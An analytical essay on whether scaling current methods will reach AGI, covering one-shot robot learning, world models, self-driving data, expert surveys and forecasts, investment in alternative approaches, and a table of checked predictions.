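Robots usually need many demonstrations per task. Three well-known systems averaged between 175 and 250, and one study of two-armed robots suggested about 8,000 for a complex task. *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-armed robot that learned 1,000 tasks from a single demonstration of each. Teaching it took 17 hours, or about a minute per task.

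Their method, MT3, doesn't train a network on the new demonstrations at all. It stores them and works as follows:

1. Given an instruction such as "open the bottle", it finds the stored demonstrations of that skill.
2. Among these, it picks the one in which the object's shape and position best match what the camera sees.
3. It estimates how the object has shifted and turned since the demonstration, and moves the gripper to the matching starting pose.
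4. It replays the recorded movement from there.

If $T_{\text{demo}}$ is the gripper's pose at the start of the demonstration and $\Delta$ is the shift and turn that would carry the old object onto the new one, the robot moves to

$$T_{\text{new}} = \Delta\,T_{\text{demo}}$$

If a mug is 20 centimetres further left and turned by 30 degrees, the starting pose shifts and turns by the same amount. Because this adjustment is calculated geometrically, the robot doesn't have to learn from examples that a mug in a new place is still a mug.

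The team tried each task twice, with the object in a new position and 5 to 20 other objects lying around. MT3 succeeded 78.25% of the time. It succeeded 68% of the time on 100 further tasks with new objects of a familiar kind. Two trials are too few to show whether the robot had mastered a particular task, but the average over 2,000 trials is reliable.

How well a skill transferred depended mostly on how much precision it needed. Wiping, stirring, placing and grasping succeeded more than 80% of the time, since small errors rarely matter in these tasks. Putting a plug in a socket was hard because it requires millimetre accuracy. With kettles, the system matched the overall shape but sometimes missed the spout and approached the kettle the wrong way round.

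Replay also has limits that better cameras won't remove. The robot doesn't look again once it starts moving, so it can't correct a slip, go around an obstacle, or adjust to a backpack that is floppier than the one in the demonstration. It also can't blend two demonstrations when the right movement lies between them. It could probably learn to set a folder on a shelf from one demonstration, but it would be poorly suited to sliding a sheet of paper into a full drawer.

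MT3 keeps the recording of each demonstration, so it meets the strict requirement that a skill outlast its demonstration. The recordings are the robot's equivalent of a notes file, and adding a task means adding a recording. But the 1,000 skills don't come from next-token prediction, and engineers built in much of the knowledge of geometry that makes them possible. In the team's controlled trials, MT3 with three demonstrations per task beat every rival method, even when the rivals had 50. The trials also give the scaling side some encouragement, because a single network that learned the whole movement was catching up fast between 10 and 50 demonstrations. The researchers expect it to overtake MT3 eventually, as Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" would predict.

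### Showing instead of training

Generalist's next model, GEN-1.5, came out in August 2026 and learns new tasks in a way that is more like a language model's in-context learning. A person records a demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds with a pair of simple grippers. The model takes the recording as input and immediately tries the same task with the objects in new positions, with no change to its weights. *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* (Li, 2026) reports that Ted Xiao, who had worked on Gemini Robotics, called this ability a "holy grail" of robotics and GEN-1.5 the best result so far.

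Li also describes a robot that had learned to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush. When the researchers replaced the brush with a banana, the robot laid the banana sideways on the table and swept with it. Given a dustpan, it pushed the blocks onto the pan with its other hand instead of sweeping, then tipped them into the bowl. The researchers had never taught it to use a banana or a dustpan for this task.

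If this happens regularly, it is much closer to one-shot skill learning than replay is, because the robot kept the goal and changed the movement. So far the evidence is mainly anecdotal. To test it, outsiders would have to choose the tasks and compare success rates with and without the demonstration. Generalist is fairly modest about what the demonstration contributes, likening it to reminding the model of something it can almost do already. A twelve-second demonstration is too short to teach anyone how to grasp. The single examples given to GPT-3 probably also worked as reminders.

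GEN-1.5 also loses the skill unless the harness saves the recording, so it satisfies only the lenient reading. This seems easy to fix, since a harness could keep a library of recordings, as MT3 does, and show the model the right one when the task comes up again.

### Half a million hours of hands

No web-scale collection of recorded hand movements exists, so robot companies have to make their own data. Generalist has people wear pincers that record their hand movements and the view from their hands. *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* reports more than half a million hours of these recordings. This method is much cheaper than Google's, in which people control robots remotely, because it needs no robot. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, the labour would cost about $10 million, a modest sum for a leading AI company.

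GEN-1's half a million hours of data amount to only one long human life spent entirely on handling things. Someone awake for 16 hours a day would take about 86 years to reach that total. This is far more practice than a child needs to stack blocks, but the ratio is far smaller than the 110,000 to one between the text a language model is trained on and the speech a child hears. The comparison leaves out the hour or so of robot data for each task.

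The evidence that more pretraining data helps is fairly good. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* compared versions of the company's 2025 model trained on different amounts of pretraining data but the same 5.6 hours of task-specific data. Versions with more pretraining had higher success rates on real robots. Pretraining reduced the need for task-specific data but didn't remove it, since the best results, up to 99%, still required plenty of it.

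The later rise from 64% to 99% is harder to interpret, because too much else changed between the two results to isolate the effect of data. Generalist AI's *GEN-1* reports that the new model sometimes needed only a tenth as much task-specific data as GEN-0. But the company also added computing power, improved its training after pretraining and smoothed the robot's controls, and it describes GEN-1 as a system more than a model.

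Ai and colleagues ran better-controlled experiments. They trained one version of π0.7 without the most varied fifth of its robot data and another without a random fifth. The first did much worse on new tasks, even though both had the same amount of data. In another test, they trained eight models on laundry data, adding slower and clumsier demonstrations in stages. The models kept improving as the data grew if it was labeled for speed and quality, but more data could make them worse if it wasn't.

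This makes a robot version of the Chinchilla law harder to write, because some hours of data improve a model more than others. Ten thousand hours in one warehouse might add less than a hundred hours in a hundred different homes. Even *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), a model trained on over 100,000 hours of real robot movements, averaged only 57.4% on the broad benchmark RoboCasa365. That was 10.8 points better than the previous best, so scores are still improving, but from a low level.

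### Predicting the world in outline

LeCun, who expects language models to stall, would train robots differently. His design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), learns from video but doesn't predict the video itself. If a tree stands behind a moving ball, predicting every pixel means predicting every leaf, which is impossible and useless to a robot. JEPA first compresses each scene into a list of numbers, and then predicts the list for a hidden or future part of the video:

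$$\text{error} = \lVert P(E(x)) - E(y) \rVert$$

Here $E$ compresses a scene, $x$ is the part given to the network, $y$ is the part withheld, and $P$ makes the prediction. The network could reduce the error to zero by giving every scene the same list. To prevent this, researchers typically use a separate, slowly changing copy of $E$ to produce the target.

Mido Assran and colleagues at Meta tested the idea on robots in 2025 with a model called V-JEPA 2. They pretrained it on more than a million hours of internet video, then added a part that predicts the effects of a robot's actions and trained that part on less than 62 hours of robot video. To get the robot to move a cup, they give the model a picture of the goal. The model predicts the results of many possible sequences of actions and picks the sequence whose result is closest to the goal. The robot performs the first action in that sequence,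 and then the model plans again.

In two laboratories that were not in its training data, the robot picked up and placed unfamiliar objects 65% to 80% of the time. That is impressive for 62 hours of robot data, since Google collected demonstrations for RT-2 over 17 months. But picking up a cup is much easier than folding a shirt. The robot also needed a picture of the desired result instead of an instruction, and took about 16 seconds to plan each action. The million hours of video count as experience too, even if nobody had to collect them with a robot. V-JEPA 2 is good evidence that a model can learn a lot about physical effects by watching, but it doesn't show that its approach would beat a vision-language-action model of the same size and training.

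According to Transformer, planning with world models still worked only on fairly short, specific tasks by 2026. Many companies that use the term still build models that predict images. Google's Genie 3 generates a realistic scene that an agent can explore, but only for a few minutes and with few possible actions. The head of Odyssey, another world-model company, called current general-purpose models "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". Transformer reports that they will need far more data to make a leap like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, so this alternative to scaling also depends on scale. To collect more data, some start-ups now pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry with cameras on their foreheads.

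There is also mixed evidence that next-token predictors can form world models. Researchers trained a small GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello and found that its internal activity represented the board, which it had never been shown. Others trained transformers on driving directions in New York until they predicted turns almost perfectly, but the map they had learned contained impossible streets. A robot relying on such a map would have trouble when a closed road forced a detour.

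The two approaches have partly merged. π0.7 can use a world model that generates an image of how the scene should look a few seconds later, such as a fridge with its door open. These images improved its shirt folding and were essential for moving food from the microwave to the fridge, the reverse of the task in its training data. This supports LeCun's view that robots benefit from predicting consequences, but not his view that the predictions should be abstract, since π0.7's world model predicts images.

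### Waymo's 200 million miles

Self-driving cars are the clearest case of machines acting daily in the physical world among people who haven't practiced with them. Transformer reports that Waymo's driving system had covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. The article's author passed her driving test after about 50 supervised hours. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is 1,500 miles, so Waymo's system had driven more than 130,000 times as far on real roads.

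The ratio exaggerates how slowly the system learns. Waymo's cars could drive long before they reached 200 million miles, and they drove most of that distance in the course of the company's business. A company also needs a great many miles to prove that its cars are safe. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without a death would prove very little. The author had also spent her whole life learning about streets, people and solid objects before her first driving lesson.

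Even so, nobody has built a car that learns to drive in anything like 50 hours. Waymo's success suggests that a very large amount of experience can make up for slow learning when one company can collect it from a whole fleet and use it everywhere. A job that exists in only one office provides no comparable source of experience. The experience also has to include rare cases, and Waymo's cars still sometimes drive in circles for no apparent reason.

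Waymo's cars also have some help. The company maps its service areas in advance, and remote staff can give a car guidance when its software has trouble with a situation, although they don't steer it. Driving requires simpler movement than most manual work, because a car has to control little more than its speed and direction while avoiding contact with other objects. The humanoid hand that DeepMind tested on ziplock bags can move in 22 independent ways, and it has to handle objects, many of which bend, slip or tear.

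## Expert surveys, forecasts and investors' bets

No trial so far has settled whether present methods are enough, so people often turn to expert opinion. The most quoted figure comes from a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a society of AI researchers. In a survey for the report, 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

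### The AAAI survey

AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025) says that 24 experienced researchers worked on the report, led by AAAI's president, Francesca Rossi. Another 475 people answered the survey. The Decoder reports that 67% of them worked in academia and 53% in North America. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that only 19% worked for companies. University researchers rarely see models before release, so they may underrate upcoming ones. Company researchers see more, but their salaries often depend on scaling, which may lead them to overrate it.

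Respondents also chose which subjects to answer questions on. AAAI (2025) reports that only 31% answered the questions on embodied AI, which covers robots, and warns that this group was self-selected. If a similar share answered the questions on AGI, the 76% would be about 112 people.

The ambiguity of the phrase "current AI approaches" is a bigger problem. OpenAI's first reasoning models were only months old at the time, so a respondent could have taken the phrase to mean larger pretraining runs, answered "unlikely", and still expected prediction plus RLVR and tools to succeed. The survey is decent evidence that researchers doubted that scaling prediction alone would succeed, but it is unclear how many also doubted that prediction combined with RLVR and tools would.

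The AAAI report's more specific criticisms, as summarized by The Decoder, include that AI systems can't learn continuously and lack the structured memory of events that people have. On physical skill, AAAI argues that an agent can't learn how to act just by reading text or watching video, but sees "no intrinsic obstacles" to robots with human-level abilities. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released a few months later, fits the first claim fairly well, since it learned mostly from video but still needed some robot data.

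### What the 2026 panel forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a more regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its members include AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", who have excellent records in forecasting contests. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the results of a round held between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

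For that round, AGI meant a commercial system that meets two conditions:

- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If this happens, the experts' median date for it is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

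Combining the experts' two median answers gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), rather than an even chance. The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are rough because the two medians may come from different experts.

None of this contradicts the AAAI result. An expert can doubt that scaling is enough and still expect AGI by 2050, because somebody may find the missing method. The definition also leaves out physical skill and doesn't mention memory, though a system probably couldn't outperform excellent professionals without retaining what it learned about a project.

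### How the question changes the answer

The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI shows how much wording can matter. According to *Futures of Intelligence* (2026), the researchers' forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for machines doing all tasks, but not until 2116 for the automation of all occupations. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every job. Apparently many people find it easier to imagine a machine doing any task they can name than a world with no human accountants, nurses or judges.

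*Futures of Intelligence* also gives two forecasts from the website Metaculus, whose users expected "weakly general AI" in February 2028 and "general AI" in July 2033. The second question has several harder conditions, including that the system can assemble a complicated model car from instructions. Some of the five-year gap is therefore probably extra time forecasters allow for physical skill.

LEAP's organisers at first misreported one of their survey results. In 2025 they asked panellists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. The average expert's answer was 23%, which the organisers presented as a 23% probability. But experts who all expect 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" may be nearly certain that most of the panel won't. The organisers corrected the report after a reader objected, according to an update on *Introducing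 LEAP*.

### Where leading researchers stand

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is close to the middle. In a 2026 podcast interview quoted by Transformer, he said existing techniques might scale up to AGI "with some innovation", and gave a roughly 50% chance that "one or two big ideas" were still missing. The difference between "some innovation" and a big idea isn't obvious. RLVR, for example, could count as either, because it changed what models can do but left the transformer and pretraining in place.

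Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, is less confident in scaling. In late 2025 he called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and said AI was "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". Before leaving Meta that year, Yann LeCun went further and ruled out reaching human-level AI "just by scaling LLMs".

Anthropic has made the boldest official forecast. In March 2025 it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* reports that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held roughly this view. The author was sceptical of the forecast.

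Sutskever, LeCun and Amodei each run a company whose strategy matches their opinion, which is a reason to give those opinions less weight. It is more informative when someone moves away from a position they are known for. François Chollet said in 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, because the industry was focusing too much on language models. eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* reports that when he launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, he argued that models did well only inside elaborate scaffolding, and that the human intelligence was in the scaffolding.

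GPT-6 Astra then scored 62.7% with the benchmark's plain harness. Chollet said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and moved his AGI forecast earlier, as Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports. He didn't conclude that AGI had arrived, and his ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. A month after Astra's release, Afifi-Sabet (2026) reprinted Chollet's old remark in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, and a reader could easily take it for a comment on the latest models.

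Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, now calls Astra impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), but he hasn't changed his theory. He had argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and he takes Astra's shorthand notes on the games as vindication. He has a point, since Astra did write down objects and rules as symbols. But he had wanted developers to combine neural networks with symbolic methods, and OpenAI hasn't announced that it built a symbolic component into Astra. If the notation came from ordinary training, supporters of scaling can also cite it as evidence for their view. Marcus says the key question is how robust the ability is, and he expects many problems on open-ended tasks.

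### Would needing a new idea buy much time?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander disputes the conclusion, common among people who think language models will stall, that AGI is far away. He grants for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm and asks how long one would take to arrive.

He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted $T$ years will probably last about $T$ more. Suppose today is equally likely to be any point in the wait between one great advance and the next. There is then a 25% chance that we are in the last quarter of the wait. If so, the $T$ years since the last advance make up at least three quarters of it, and at most $T/3$ years remain. In general, the chance that the next advance arrives within $t$ years is

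$$P(t) = \frac{t}{T+t}$$

The transformer was nine years old when Alexander wrote, and he dates modern deep learning to 2010, sixteen years earlier.

| Chance that the next advance has arrived | Years from 2026, if it is as big as the transformer | Years from 2026, if it is as big as deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | about 5 |
| 50% | 9 | 16 |
| 75% | 27 | 48 |

Alexander emphasises the first row. He writes that three to five years is about as long as people who believe in language models alone expect AGI to take. This comparison makes his argument look stronger than it is, because it sets the early end of one forecast against what seems to be the typical figure of another. The new paradigm would have even odds of arriving by 2035 or 2042. He is still right that a stall in language models doesn't imply a long wait for AGI, and both dates are earlier than the LEAP experts' median.

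The exact rule matters little for the 25% figure. Suppose instead that great advances arrive at random, with the same chance every year, and keep the median wait of nine years. The 25% point then moves from 3 years to 3.7. Other assumptions matter much more:

- **The size of the missing idea.** Byrnes thinks the missing piece is a learning algorithm. If it ranks with backpropagation, the method for training layered networks that became popular in 1986, then $T$ is 40 and the 25% point is 13 years away.
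- **The number of ideas.** Hassabis said one or two. If AGI needs two transformer-sized advances, one after the other, and each has a median wait of nine years, the random-arrival version gives a 25% chance within about 12 years and even odds within about 22.
- **Whether the next advance is the right one.** The next great idea might make models cheaper and do nothing for memory. If there is an even chance of that, the chance of getting the right idea on the first try within three years is 12.5%.

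Alexander anticipates two objections. One is that researchers have already found the easy ideas. He replies that there are far more researchers now and that AI will increasingly help them, so the rule may even underestimate the pace of progress. The other is that a new paradigm would take years to exploit, as the transformer did between 2017 and ChatGPT. He answers that companies spent most of those five years scaling up, and they now have the computers. This answer is convincing for a method that trains on existing text. It is less convincing for robots or world models, because companies would still have to record the data, such as people folding laundry, and more chips wouldn't speed up the recording.

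He also argues that AI companies won't seriously pursue alternatives while scaling still works. If it stops working, he expects them to try existing proposals and progress to resume from where language models left off. Those proposals include methods for updating weights that researchers have tested on models of up to 14 billion parameters. But commenters on Astral Codex Ten disagreed about whether companies are holding back. One thought continual learning was mainly a matter of cost and practicality, and would become attractive if gains from scaling dwindled. Another replied that a system may have to be trained as a continual learner from the start, and that companies are already working on every available approach. If so, they have fewer quick solutions left to try, and a stall could last longer than the "few months of confusion" that Alexander expects.

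### What investors have paid for

Transformer lists the sums raised by several companies pursuing other approaches. AMI Labs, which is developing LeCun's designs, raised over $1 billion in 2026. World Labs, which builds models that generate three-dimensional scenes, raised $1 billion, and Odyssey raised $310 million. David Silver raised over $1 billion for his reinforcement-learning company, Ineffable Intelligence. Unreasonable Labs, which combines language models with symbolic reasoning, raised $13.5 million.

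Together that is about $3.3 billion. Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July, gives an estimate of about $600 billion for the industry's capital spending in 2026, or some 180 times as much. The ratio doesn't show how likely investors think scaling is to work, because most of the larger sum buys data centres, which earn money from today's models and could also train a model with a new architecture. Wiblin points out that the industry could become profitable without superintelligence if current revenue trends continued for another couple of years.

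The smaller sum doesn't show much confidence in the alternatives either. World Labs' investors paid $1 billion at a reported valuation of $5 billion, so they own roughly a fifth of the company. If success would make it worth $500 billion, their share would be worth $100 billion, and a 1% chance of success would be enough to break even on average. Fashion also influences funding. AMI Labs' own chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted in March that within six months "every company will call itself a world model to raise funding".

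Some companies are investing in both scaling and alternatives to it. Google DeepMind builds world models as well as Gemini, and OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the original transformer paper, to study new architectures. This suggests that people with access to the strongest models consider further architectural research worthwhile, and it is better evidence of that than a funding round. But a rich company would make such a hire even if it thought the transformer would probably be enough.

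Oak Lab, which Rich Sutton founded with Khurram Javed, is the bet most directly concerned with memory. Sequoia Capital describes the company's goal as a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain. Sutton says language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, and that the ideas behind continual backpropagation make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". His team's published experiments don't establish that, because they mainly showed how a network can keep its ability to learn new things. The founders also call synthetic data "a big mistake", but most of the improvement in the Sleep experiments came from text the model wrote for itself. A large model that kept learning under Oak Lab's method would be much stronger evidence for the method than the size of the company's next funding round.

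### Predictions that have come due

Both sides have made predictions specific enough to check. One of the clearest is the title of a 2025 forum post, *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*.

| Prediction | Who made it, and when | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained on text will never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | LeCun, January 2022 | Wrong: chatbots could explain this within about a year |
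| AI agents will need about another decade to work | Andrej Karpathy, October 2025 | He reversed his view two months later |
| Models that solve new games will need far more moves than people | ARC Prize, before March 2026 | Wrong by September |
| There will be no AGI on 1 January 2030 | Forum post, 2025 | Open |
| More than a million Tesla robotaxis will be on the road in 2020 | Elon Musk, April 2019 | Wrong: there were none |
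| AI will write 90% of code within three to six months | Amodei, March 2025 | Missed: Anthropic put its own share at 80% in mid-2026 |
| AI will match Nobel winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027 | Anthropic, March 2025 | Open for a few more months |

The sceptics' failed predictions are mostly about what a model could learn, while the optimists' are about how soon AI would take over whole kinds of work. But seven predictions are too few to show which side forecasts better, and people tend to remember the boldest ones.

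LeCun's mistake was about physical knowledge rather than physical skill. A chatbot can know what happens to the cup when the table is pushed and still be unable to push the table. Musk's prediction was about physical skill, but for cars rather than language models, so its failure is little evidence about next-token prediction.

Karpathy, a programmer and former OpenAI researcher, had listed the lack of continual learning among his reasons for expecting a long wait. Wiblin says agents became useful anyway, even though he saw no progress on continual learning. More scaling and reinforcement learning made each step reliable enough for people to delegate long tasks. So at least for well-specified software projects, continual learning wasn't the obstacle many had thought. This doesn't show that models were gaining the ability, and the first clear gains from practice on Epoch AI's board game came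 months later.

When OpenAI's o3 scored under 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* called this clear evidence that AI fell far short of human-level general intelligence, but added that a human-level score wouldn't be evidence of general intelligence. Strictly, both claims can't be true, because if failing a test makes a hypothesis less likely, passing must make it at least slightly more likely. The increase can be tiny, though. If a model has a 10% chance of being generally intelligent, generally intelligent models always pass, and other models pass 90% of the time, then failing lowers the chance to zero but passing raises it only to 11%. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* more carefully said that a high score would show incremental progress towards AGI. GPT-6.2 has since scored 95.8%.

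Expert panels have also tended to underestimate the speed of progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. That is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year over fifteen years, and AI reached this milestone in 2026. In the panel's spring 2026 round, the median expert expected the longest task that models complete 80% of the time on METR's benchmark to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the round had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

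Both forecasts concern work that a program can check, where RLVR is strongest, so they don't show that the experts are equally pessimistic about lasting memory or robots. The most specific predictions about memory, Lambert's for 2027 and Patel's for 2032, are still unresolved.
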